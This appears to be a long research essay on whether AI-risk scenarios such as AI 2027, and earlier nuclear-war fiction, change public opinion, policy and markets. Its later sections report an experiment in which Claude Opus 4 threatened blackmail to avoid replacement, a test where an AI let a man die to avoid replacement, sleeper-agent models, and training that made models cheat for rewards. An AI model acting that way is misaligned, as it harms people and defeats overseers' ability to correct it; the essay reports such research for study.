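Meyer said he wanted to reach "the guy who's waiting for The Flying Nun to come on", referring to a light 1960s comedy. David Craig, who wrote a book about the film, says in GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023) that it drew a larger audience than news programmes about the arms race. ABC17 News notes that today's viewers are scattered across streaming services. People who bought Jacobsen's *Nuclear War* or opened *AI 2027* already had at least some interest in the subject. If they are more worried than other people, much of that worry may predate their reading.

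The effect of publicity probably carries over to *AI 2027*. Many more people have heard about it in interviews, news stories and arguments online than have read it. A survey that compared readers with non-readers would miss any change the publicity caused in both groups, and some of the difference it found would come from the readers' earlier interest rather than from the story.

The film's lack of effect on policy views is a less reliable guide to how newer scenarios will affect opinion. Americans had lived with nuclear weapons for 38 years when the film was shown, and most had already made up their minds about a nuclear freeze. Fiske found that young or politically inexperienced viewers learned the most from it. Few people have spent decades thinking about misaligned AI, so a story about it may do more to change which policies they support. Both *AI 2027* and *Nuclear War* also explain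 how the disaster comes about, which the film hardly does, so they could change how likely readers think it is as well as how horrible they think it would be.

Schofield and Pavelchak's results are more worrying for anyone who writes to prompt action. Fiske advised pairing a frightening message with something ordinary people can do and believe will work. Sagan's article on nuclear winter had included a box inviting readers to write to Reagan and the Soviet leader, which Powell considers feeble compared with the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Jacobsen deliberately offers no plan, and Saffron Huang found nothing in *AI 2027* about what she herself should do.

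## Experiments on stories about AI risk

Experiments on messages about AI can randomly assign what people read, whereas researchers could not choose who watched *The Day After*. So far, these experiments have mostly tested headlines, articles and very short stories. Nobody appears to have published a randomised test of *AI 2027*, its video adaptation or any other scenario of that length.

### How stories might persuade

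Psychologists call immersion in a story "narrative transportation". Absorbed readers picture the events, follow them from cause to effect, and argue back less than they would with an essay. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists four things that encourage transportation: relevance to the reader's own life, plausible circumstances, mental imagery and a coherent chain of causes. Jacobsen's countdown and the chapters of *AI 2027* have a strong chain of causes, but neither has much to do with a particular reader's life. This may matter because events that seem remote in time, place or likelihood tend to stay abstract.

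People also tend to respond more strongly to one person in trouble than to many. *The Day After* gave viewers individuals to care about, whereas Jacobsen's characters have no names and the main characters of *AI 2027* are companies, governments and AIs.

The effect of fear should depend on whether people think anything can be done. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* outlines the best-known theory, the extended parallel process model. It holds that people who see both a serious threat and an effective response try to deal with the threat. People who see a threat but no way to reduce it deal with their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing it down or rejecting the message. If the theory is right, a scenario that frightens readers and offers them nothing to do could lead some of them to avoid the subject.

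### A small average advantage

Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, pooled many experiments and found that, on average, stories moved people towards the views the stories supported. The correlations were 0.17 for beliefs, 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour, where 0 would mean no effect, although only five results concerned behaviour. If half of all the people in an experiment end up agreeing with the message, a correlation of 0.17 means that roughly 58 in 100 of those who read the story agree, compared with 42 in 100 of those who didn't.

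Those experiments compared a story with no message or an irrelevant one. Someone choosing between a scenario and a report needs to know how stories compare with other formats. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reanalysed 30 meta-analyses covering 1,149 studies, each of which compared two versions of a message. Stories were more persuasive than other formats, but the average correlation was only 0.07, equivalent to persuading about 53 people in 100 rather than 47. The paper also calculated the range in which the result of a new, similar study would probably fall.

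| Choice | Average advantage (correlation) | Likely range for a new study |
|---|---|---|
| One identifiable victim instead of none | 0.05 | −0.17 to 0.27 |
| Story instead of another format | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.24 |
| Stronger threat instead of a weaker one | 0.10 | −0.40 to 0.55 |
| Vivid wording instead of plain | 0.15 | −0.17 to 0.44 |
| Recommended action shown as more effective | 0.20 | −0.15 to 0.50 |
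| Recommended action shown as easier for the audience to take | 0.20 | −0.14 to 0.50 |

Every range in the table includes negative numbers, so an author who chooses a story over a report should expect it to do worse sometimes. A story and a report might both change many minds and still differ very little in their effect, so the small averages don't mean that messages fail to persuade.

The medium might matter too. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* pooled 25 studies and reported a significant effect for audio and video stories but not for printed ones, which would favour the *AI 2027* video over the website. But O'Keefe and Hoeken, using the same studies, calculated a small advantage of 0.055 for print as well. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* suggests that statistics are better suited to changing beliefs and attitudes, and stories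 to changing what people intend to do. If so, the supplements to *AI 2027* would be the right place to argue that superintelligence is coming soon, and the story would be better for making readers want to act.

The evidence on fear is harder to interpret. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) describes a field split between people who are sure that frightening messages work and people who are sure that they backfire. It is the most comprehensive meta-analysis on the subject, but O'Keefe and Hoeken left it out of their review because it mixes experiments that compare a frightening message with no message and experiments that compare it with a milder one.

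*Threatening communication* pooled the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and then measured behaviour. A stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, by 0.31 standard deviations, and greater efficacy changed it only when the threat was high, by 0.71. Six experiments are not many, but efficacy also has a larger average advantage than threat in the table. In a health campaign, the recommended action is often something one person can do, such as getting vaccinated, whereas a reader of *AI 2027* can do nothing so direct about Agent-4.

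### Short stories about AI

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, by Ward and colleagues, compared stories that followed a single victim with stories that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or AI-designed chemical weapons. Concern about AI rose after both versions, and rose slightly more after the version with a victim. The difference was 0.06 on the measure of concern, with a standard error of 0.03, so the true difference could be anything from almost zero to about 0.12.

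Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to vividness. Readers rated the victim stories as more vivid, and after the researchers adjusted for those ratings, the remaining effect was small enough to be due to chance. This explanation is plausible but less certain than the main result, because readers who were alarmed by a story for some other reason might also have rated it as vivid. One caption in the researchers' summary reverses the vividness result, apparently by mistake.

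The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was the only one set in a hypothetical future; the others came from news reports. This suggests that scenario writers can write compelling stories without real victims to describe. But it is only one story, and a nerve agent may simply be more frightening than a deepfake.

The experiment closest to a randomised test of a scenario tested AI experts. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 researchers and engineers and randomly gave each one of four passages to read. Field chose one, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, as a vivid and emotional scenario of the near future. Two others were warnings by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy, and the fourth was a *Wired* article that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction.

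Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the shift could have been due to chance, and the scenario did no better than the *Wired* article. Readers found Russell's sober explanation the most convincing of the four. One expert, asked what was wrong with the reading, wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

Scenarios may still affect experts despite this result. Only 87 people reached the questions after the passage, about 22 for each text. With groups that small and answers that varied so widely, comparing final answers would reliably detect only a difference of at least about one point on Field's five-point scale, and few people change their minds that much after reading for five minutes.

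In an even smaller pilot, 42 people from an online discussion group estimated the chances of various kinds of American-Chinese cooperation on AI. About half of them first imagined being an American president whose advisers recommend a military strike because China's AI has begun to improve itself. These people put the chances of cooperation 5 to 9 percentage points higher than the others, although 38 percent of them authorised the strike. With so few participants, this is only weak evidence against the idea that stories about a race make readers give up on cooperation.

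### Writing the story yourself

The most careful recent experiments on stories and policy used stories about a medical delay and a cyberattack, not dangerous AI. Ashkinaze and colleagues built a program that asks people about their lives, invents the beginning of a story about them, and suggests short continuations as they write the rest. In one experiment, with 1,007 Americans, some participants spent about six minutes writing about a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist, caused by cuts to training grants. In the other, with 894 people, some wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily lives. The researchers randomly assigned other participants to read an expert's story on the same topic or to use the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

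In both experiments, people who wrote about the risk felt it was closer to their own lives than people who read the expert's story did. The gap was 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 64th or 65th.

Policy views changed accordingly in only one of the two cases. Compared with reading the expert's story, writing raised support for satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations but support for science funding by only 0.16. The writers were not clearly more supportive of science funding than people who had written about celebrities.

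Prior knowledge explains part of this. Almost all the change in policy views on science funding came from people who had said they knew little about the subject. The effect on people who knew more was close to zero. Similarly, researchers found that inexperienced viewers learned the most from *The Day After*.

The researchers also measured how absorbed people were. When they compared the writers with those who read the expert's story, they found that writing changed attitudes mainly by making the issue feel personally relevant, and that absorption added little. This finding rests on correlations, since people weren't randomly assigned to find satellites personally relevant. The comparison on science funding has another weakness. The expert's story was about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment, so the two groups differed in which consequences of funding they considered, as well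 as in whether they read or wrote.

Participants in Kokotajlo's forecasting workshops come closer to doing this than readers of *AI 2027* do. If personal relevance matters more than absorption, an hour of writing about one's own job in 2030 might change more minds than an hour of reading the scenario, but nobody has compared the two.

### Headlines and dates

The largest experiments on AI catastrophe used news headlines rather than stories. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with their opening lines, on AI as a threat to humanity, on its present harms or on its benefits, while a control group saw none. The experiments tested a common complaint about writers of catastrophe scenarios, that they draw attention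 away from the bias, misinformation and job losses AI is already causing.

They found little sign of this. In two of the experiments, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. Even people who had just read about extinction still thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

One result did suggest that catastrophe headlines distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who saw these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of questions tested. In the third and largest experiment, the same rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The worry about distraction therefore has little support for headlines. This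 may not hold for *AI 2027*, because someone who spends an evening reading it has more time to become preoccupied with it than someone who glances at five headlines.

Telling people a date for AI's arrival seems, alone, to have little effect on their views about AI and jobs. In an experiment with 2,440 Americans, described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some participants that AI able to take over a wide range of jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave others no date. The dates hardly changed people's expectations of when jobs would disappear, or their support for retraining and a universal basic income.

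Only the most distant date, 2060, significantly increased worry about losing work. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more believable than a warning of imminent disruption. The result could also be luck, since the experiment tested three dates and only one had a significant effect. But the experiment doesn't support the idea that a nearer year alarms people more, and the year in the title of *AI 2027* may have put off some of the readers it was supposed to alert. The experiment took place in March 2024 and asked about jobs, so people might respond differently to a warning about extinction, or to any warning now that AI has improved so much.

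Tone may matter more than timing. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, fearful messages about extinction from AI raised people's sense of the risk the most. Hopeful messages increased support for regulation the most, partly because they made regulation seem more likely to work. Fearful messages had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. The result for regulation fits the research on efficacy. It also suggests that the catastrophe in *AI 2027* might make readers take the danger seriously, while the plan in *AI 2040* might make them think governments could do something about it.

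### Before and after an article or a talk

Several other researchers surveyed people before and after showing them a message, with no comparison group. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of threats to human survival, ran ten such surveys, each with 50 American or Dutch participants. According to Otto's *Paper Summary* (2023), each group read one article or watched one video, such as a CNN report featuring Stephen Hawking or a clip of Elon Musk. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Videos raised awareness more than articles did.

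Some of this increase may have come from asking people twice, since those who have just watched a warning can guess what the researchers hope to see. A few people jumping from 5 percent to 80 can also raise an average considerably. The researchers counted anyone whose estimate fell as showing no effect, so the reported share of people who became more aware is not offset by those whose estimates fell.

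A separate informal poll suggests that such answers are unsteady. About 500 people gave a probability that AI would destroy or disempower humanity, read a short argument, and answered again. Twenty percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it, and the average rose by little more than one percentage point. One argument, included as a decoy, was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and people rated it among the most compelling.

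Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a longer text in a side test for *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, a study of how writers describe AI. They had 97 people read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks, which they called the Doomsday packet. Afterwards, the readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. Their answers on AI's effect on society were roughly 147,000 times more likely if their views had changed than if they had not.

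The study left unclear whether the packet made people more afraid of losing control of AI, the subject of *AI 2027*. The researchers asked different questions about loss of control before and after, which makes a real change harder to see. They also changed the questions about safety testing, which may account for some of the change in those answers. Four other groups read neutral articles about AI and answered the same surveys. They could have served as a comparison, but Hou and colleagues analysed the Doomsday readers separately.

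*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports two surveys of an audience at Harvard, taken before and after an event in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, summarised the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes. Of roughly 180 people in the room, 89 answered both surveys. On average, they put the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, at 50.5 percent before the event and 56.9 percent after it.

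| How much people had already heard about the risk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views most, as they had in the experiments on science funding. The result for self-described experts comes from two people lowering their estimates, which could easily be chance. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so someone shaken by the talk might have decided in hindsight that they had known little.

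The Harvard audience also started with an unusually high estimate of the risk. Its median was about 50 percent before Soares spoke, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers in a 2023 survey. Soares was also an author of the study, and some of the audience may have wanted to be polite, although their answers were anonymous. The event was an argument with objections and replies, so it gives little evidence of how a story would have affected the same people.

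### Nine million views

The only numbers available for *AI 2027* itself are audience figures. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity, turned the scenario into a video presented by Aric Floyd and hoped for 15,000 to 50,000 views. The video had 8.9 million by December 2025, and Messinger and Floyd (2026) reported in *New Video* the following March that it had passed 10 million.

By December, people had spent 1.4 million hours watching the video, or about nine and a half minutes per view. That is 29 percent of its length, so many viewers must have left before the end. Of the viewers who rated it, 97 percent chose "like", but only about 4 percent of views led to a like. Critics in the comments found it too speculative or alarmist, or objected that language models only predict text.

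None of this shows whether anyone changed their mind. Suppose the 8.9 million views came from 6 million people. If one in 50 came away wanting stricter rules for AI companies, the video would have created 120,000 supporters, but the view count could be the same if nobody did. 80,000 Hours says it has no good data on who watches or whether watching changes what they do. It guesses that an hour of viewing is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. The team also wanted viewers to act on what they had learned, but wasn't sure what to ask of them.

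Reach may still be the best argument for scenarios. If a story and a report persuade their readers about equally well, as the pooled studies suggest, whichever attracts more people will change more minds. 80,000 Hours believes the story kept people watching. But the video also had a charming presenter, film-quality lighting, titles the team tested and revised, and a newsletter sent to 500,000 people. A well-made documentary with the same budget and no fictional plot might have done as well.

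### The experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test how much the story itself matters by randomly showing some people the *AI 2027* video and others a documentary of equal length with the same dates, chip counts and reasons for expecting misalignment, but no plot. A third group would watch something unrelated. Comparing the first two groups would show what the story adds, and comparing each with the third would show the effect of the message in that form.

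The hardest part of comparing a story with a documentary would be writing the documentary. If the story shows Agent-4 sabotaging research while the documentary says only that AIs might deceive their developers, the story's viewers get an extra idea as well as a plot. The documentary would have to describe the same kind of sabotage as a possibility.

If the story's advantage matches the average correlation of 0.07 that O'Keefe and Hoeken found, the researchers would need about 870 people per group to detect it reliably. If a third of participants didn't return for a later survey, they would have to start with about 1,300 per group, or 3,900 altogether. That is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third experiment alone. Hou and colleagues paid $16.50 for a task that took 38 minutes on average. At that rate, the first session would cost about $64,000, compared with the roughly $160,000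 that 80,000 Hours spent making the video.

Besides measuring concern, researchers should ask how likely people think an AI takeover is, which policies they support, and whether they think those policies or their own actions would help. They could also give participants the chance to sign a petition or write to a politician, since people often don't act on their stated intentions.

Researchers should then ask everyone the same questions again three to six months later. Nearly all the AI experiments measured people's responses within minutes, and people's increased attention to nuclear war in 1983 faded within weeks. Otto cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted. News about AI in the meantime would reach all three groups, so it would not explain a difference between them.

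People may be more likely to finish a story by choice, but an experiment that pays them to watch to the end can't measure this. The researchers could offer an unpaid fourth group a link to either the story or the documentary, chosen at random, and record how many people opened it and how long they stayed. If the two changed minds equally well in the paid groups but twice as many unpaid people finished the story, that would be a good reason to keep writing fiction.

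## Whether scenarios change decisions

Scenario writers ultimately want to influence decision-makers such as presidents, legislators and investors. Few of them fill in surveys, so the evidence comes from diaries, speeches, transcripts and share prices, which are easy to misread. A minister who mentions a film in a speech may have changed policy because of it, or may only want a vivid example for a policy chosen months earlier.

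To credit a scenario with a decision, we should be able to show that the decision-maker saw it, gave it as a reason, and then did something they had not been doing or planning. We should also be able to rule out other explanations, which is usually the hardest part because presidents read intelligence reports and worry about elections in the same weeks that they watch films. A scenario that fails this test could still have mattered, since people forget where they picked up an idea, but outsiders couldn't tell its influence from coincidence.

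### Reagan's diary

Ronald Reagan is the most promising case because he kept a diary. According to his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October, he watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David, six weeks before the broadcast. He wrote that it was "powerfully done" and "left me greatly depressed". He noted that ABC had sold none of its 25 advertising spots and said he could see why. He couldn't say whether the film would help the antinuclear campaigners. His own reaction was that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war".

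The film upset Reagan but did not turn him against nuclear deterrence. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 18 November, two days before the broadcast, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that his administration would take it over and say it showed why they must "keep on doing what we're doing". Secretary of State George Shultz was to appear on ABC right after the broadcast.

Shultz's appearance passes the test. The president had seen the film and named it as the reason, and without the film there would have been no programme for Shultz to appear on. But the decision was about publicity, and it was meant to protect the existing policy on nuclear weapons.

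Gizmodo concludes from the diary that Reagan thought the film validated his tough approach to the Soviet Union. It omits the part of the November entry where Reagan and Shultz discussed gathering a small group of experts to help open channels to Moscow. Reagan thought the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone should tell them America had no such intention. This sounds like the start of a more conciliatory policy.

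Reagan didn't connect the idea with the film, though. That same day the secretary of defence and the country's top general briefed him on the complete American plan for a nuclear attack, and he called the briefing "a most sobering experience". The military chiefs had spent two years on the plan after he asked for it in October 1981. Within six weeks the president saw a fictional nuclear war and a real plan for one, and his diary doesn't show how much each influenced him. A NATO exercise earlier in November had also alarmed some Soviet officials, although historians disagree about how alarmed they were and when Reagan found out.

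David Craig makes a larger claim in the subtitle of his book *Apocalypse Television*, that the film "helped end the Cold War". In *The Power of Movies, Then and Now*, a favourable review of the book, the historian Intondi (2024) writes that Reagan was aware of the film, the freeze movement and a rally of a million people in New York in 1982, and that they were part of why he changed course. In this account, the change led him to sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987 and to argue that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The treaty abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

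The order of events makes it hard to give the film much of the credit.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1981 | Reagan offers to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviets scrap their equivalents |
| April 1982 | Reagan says on the radio that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" |
| October 1983 | Reagan watches *The Day After* |
| November 1983 | New American missiles arrive in West Germany and the Soviets leave the arms talks |
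| January 1984 | Reagan gives a conciliatory speech about relations with Moscow |
| March 1985 | Mikhail Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader |
| February 1987 | Gorbachev drops his demand that a missile treaty also cover American missile defence |
| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the treaty |

Reagan had proposed the treaty's central bargain and used the famous sentence well before he saw the film. The film depressed him, but that doesn't explain the biggest change between 1983 and 1987, which was that a new leader in Moscow accepted terms his predecessors had refused.

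Reagan's speech of January 1984 is a better candidate for the film's influence, because he gave it three months after watching the tape and the speech's tone was new. But by then the missiles were in Germany, so he could negotiate from a stronger position, and he faced an election that autumn. The film may well have strengthened his existing wish to avoid nuclear war.

Intondi's diary evidence is also weaker than it looks. His review has Reagan writing that he was "deeply affected", but in the October entry Reagan wrote "greatly depressed" and went on to write about the need for a deterrent. Intondi adds that the clearest sign of the film's success is that we are all alive. The film's conservative critics could use the same reasoning to credit the missiles.

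### Jacobsen's readers in government

Officials also reacted to *A House of Dynamite*, a more recent nuclear film, mainly by arguing about how to describe their policy. The film prompted the Missile Defense Agency's memo and Senator Edward Markey's letter about it, but neither changed how many interceptors the United States buys or how it would use them.

It is unclear whether Jacobsen's book has changed an official decision. Sales and reviews don't show that it has, and the lieutenant general who read it before publication did so to help her check the story. A senator who cited the book while introducing a bill might already have supported the idea. Markey, for instance, had been proposing since 2016, eight years before the book came out, that a president should need the consent of Congress for a nuclear first strike. If he cited it now, that wouldn't show that it had changed his mind. Better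 evidence would be a legislator who had opposed the idea, read the book and changed sides.

### What Vance took from AI 2027

Vice President JD Vance is the most senior official known to have read *AI 2027*. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he was worried about AI and had "read the paper of the guy that you had on". The guest was Kokotajlo, whom Douthat had interviewed on his podcast earlier that month (Douthat 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Vance said he had not listened to that episode.

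Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied, "The honest answer to that is that I don't know." He said Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if the United States paused and China didn't.

People who discussed the answer online drew opposite conclusions. One critic thought *AI 2027* had failed completely if it was supposed to make the White House take a pause seriously, because the thriller about racing a Chinese company had drowned out the safety message. Others thought the answer was a remarkable result for a single piece of writing. In their view, Washington had spent a decade treating every new technology as a contest with China, yet the vice president didn't dismiss a pause and raised a sensible question about whether China would join it. The critic replied that officials who have to choose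 between pausing and beating China will always reject the pause.

Vance seems to have absorbed only part of the plot. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese system is misaligned too, so if that system won the race, the Chinese government would lose control along with everyone else. A reader who accepted this would fear that a Chinese project that didn't pause might let its AI escape, whereas Vance feared that China would use its AI to rule Americans. But he was giving a short answer to an unexpected question, and may have understood the story better than the answer suggests.

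It is harder to show that Vance did anything differently. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, he had told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". His later "I don't know" is softer, but people also express doubt more readily on a podcast than in a speech to foreign governments. The administration did not change its policy. In June, a month after the interview, it removed the word "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, and it kept trying to block state laws on AI.

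Its policy did begin to change in the first half of 2026, when officials discussed having the government review powerful models before their release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, attributes the change to that company's Mythos model, which was so good at finding ways to break into computers that the government considered it a security risk. A working model is a more likely cause than a story that one official had read a year earlier. Perhaps *AI 2027* helped some people see what Mythos meant, but establishing that would require an official's notes or testimony.

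The story did more for its authors' standing. The AI Futures Project gave its essay *AI 2040* to Axios first, and Axios' *First look* (2026) introduced the group by mentioning that Vance had read its earlier work. Some supporters had argued in 2025 that a famous story would achieve little in government unless its authors followed it with meetings, draft bills and a coalition to back them. Vance's attention may have made such meetings easier to get.

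### A hearing about the same fears

On 25 June 2025, twelve weeks after *AI 2027* came out, a U.S. House committee on competition with China held a hearing on AI. The subject was very close to the scenario's, but nobody mentions *AI 2027* in the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, showed it another scenario, a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He said that this "nightmare scenario should be a wake-up call for Congress". He was already working on a bill to require that advanced AI be aligned with human values, so the film illustrated his proposal but probably didn't prompt it.

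Some of the testimony sounds like *AI 2027*. In a written statement, Beall (2025), of an advocacy group called the AI Policy Network, told the committee that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived" and that the United States might need a treaty with China. He cited Nobel laureates and the Cuban missile crisis but no scenario. When he spoke, he left out the line about survival and recommended a "narrow dialogue" with China if uncontrollable AI seemed imminent.

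Representative Moran asked about AI that does its own research and development, which sets off the takeoff in the story. Beall called this the point where the danger starts. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that nobody would want a system to design its own successor if that system occasionally tries to blackmail people.

Clark was referring to an experiment that came up repeatedly during the hearing. Anthropic had told its model Claude Opus 4 that it was an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Krishnamoorthi described a related test in which an AI let a man die to avoid replacement. Representative Dunn called the blackmail "a disturbing scenario" and asked whether he should worry. Clark said no, because AI companies study such behaviour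 and publish the results. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese AI could act one way for six months and another way afterwards. Clark said that developers can build such "sleeper agents" and that they are very hard to detect, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

These experiments are scenarios too, with an invented company and executive, but the researchers recorded what the AI did instead of scripting it. That may explain why the experiments interested the committee so much. A sceptical legislator can doubt that the situation would arise, but can't say that an author made up the AI's response.

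The hearing also shows why similar language is poor evidence of influence. Clark said that powerful AI could be "buildable by late 2026 or early 2027", which was Anthropic's own forecast. Beall mentioned a "San Francisco consensus" that such systems might arrive before anyone was ready. A member of Congress who talks about 2027 could have got the date from any of these people without hearing of *AI 2027*.

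### The Citrini sell-off

Investors leave a clearer record than politicians because their decisions show up in prices within minutes. On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small firm with a popular finance newsletter, published a 7,000-word scenario called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". Written as if in June 2028, it describes AI agents replacing huge numbers of white-collar workers. The workers then stop spending, and the damage spreads through the financial system.

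The next day the Dow Jones index, which tracks 30 large American companies, lost more than 800 points. DePorre (2026), a market commentator, reported that afternoon that only 27 percent of stocks had risen. He called Citrini's scenario the main reason for the selling, although its authors had clearly said it was not a prediction. According to Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, many of the companies named in the scenario fell sharply. The software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9 percent, and IBM lost 13 percent. Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) more cautiously suggested that self-published fiction had perhaps, for the first time, helped push the market down, but was only part of the cause.

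The timing fits, because American stock markets are closed on Sundays and Monday was the first full day on which investors could react. But they also had other weekend news to react to. TheStreet Pro noted that the financial media spent most of Monday blaming President Trump's attempts to save his tariffs.

Tariffs should hurt companies that import goods more than companies that sell security software, so the fall in software shares points to fear of AI. But investors could have had that fear without Citrini. Earlier in the month, the AI executive Matt Shumer had compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic reached America, in an essay that had 85 million views, according to Fortune (2026). News about a single company can also lower its share price. IBM is one of the 30 companies in the Dow, so whatever caused its fall also caused some of the Dow's 800-point drop.

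A fairer test would compare the share prices of companies in the scenario with those of similar companies it didn't mention. If both groups fell equally, investors were probably reacting to AI in general. If the named companies fell further, the scenario probably influenced which shares investors sold, unless those companies were the most vulnerable to begin with.

The falls were also too large to reflect a calm reassessment. Suppose a software company would lose 60 percent of its value in the crisis that Citrini describes. To justify a 9 percent fall in its shares, investors would have to raise their estimate of the chance of that crisis by about 15 percentage points (0.09 divided by 0.6). That is a large revision to base on a story with an invented ending. Some investors may have thought the crisis no more likely than before and sold because they expected others to sell.

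By Thursday, the large trading firm Citadel Securities had published a rebuttal. According to Lichtenberg's summary in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026), the firm argued that the real crisis was ignorance of basic economics. Like Reagan's staff in 1983, the firm thought the story was influential enough to need an answer.

The scenario probably caused some of Monday's selling, though nobody can say how much. Investors had read it, and people in the market cited it as a reason that day. It could also change decisions more easily than *The Day After* or *AI 2027* could. An investor can sell a share in seconds without anyone's agreement and buy it back the next day, whereas a president who wants a treaty needs advisers, senators and a rival government to agree.

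### Stories that encourage a race

A scenario may also change decisions in ways its authors didn't want. Gary Marcus, a scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, argues in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that many of the story's talking points have turned up in Washington. He says such material is practically marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, because investors who believe that human-level AI is imminent will give the companies astounding amounts of money.

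The House hearing offers some support for the worry that frightening people about AI makes them want to develop it faster. Representative Johnson said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members. He concluded, "Okay. I get it. We have got to win," and asked whether it was risky to put data centres abroad. Representative Torres wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. Even Krishnamoorthi showed machines that no human controls and then went straight on to China's push to dominate AI, though he added that nobody should release an American or Chinese system until they know it is safe.

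As far as the transcript shows, none of them was responding to *AI 2027*, and the talk of a race is older than the story. Representative Moulton reminded his colleagues that he had warned about losing an AI arms race in a newspaper article two years earlier. Marcus is right that *AI 2027* and official Washington describe the situation in similar terms, but *AI 2027* could have borrowed those terms from Washington. It was meant to predict what the American government would do, so it made sense to use the government's own language.

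Kokotajlo's reply that companies determined to race would find another excuse is hard to test, because nobody can know what would have happened in 2025 if his team had kept quiet. He made a more useful point in an interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. He said that officials who have no plan and expect to muddle through should also write down what that would look like, and that *AI 2027* may be what they would end up with. On this view, the race in the story is a result of doing nothing special, and leaving it out would have made the forecast worse. But Vance asked whether China would pause too, and *AI 2040*, much of which addresses that question, came out 14 months later.

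### Stories in the training data

People also worry about a second self-fulfilling prophecy that doesn't depend on human readers. Language models learn by predicting enormous amounts of text, including stories in which AIs deceive their makers. A model that has learned that it is an AI might then act like the AIs in those stories.

Experiments suggest that training a model on descriptions of AI misbehaviour can make it more likely to misbehave. In early 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave a model extra training on invented documents that described AIs like it as prone to cheating for rewards. The model became more inclined to cheat, even though the documents described cheating without demonstrating it. The kind of training that companies normally do afterwards removed the worst of the behaviour but left subtler traces.

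In January 2026, a group at Geodesic Research, a small AI safety organisation, trained models from scratch with different amounts of text about how AIs behave. The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Extra documents about misaligned AIs made the models choose misaligned actions more often in tests, while extra documents about well-behaved AIs reduced the share of such choices from 45 to 9 percent. Later training reduced these differences but did not eliminate them.

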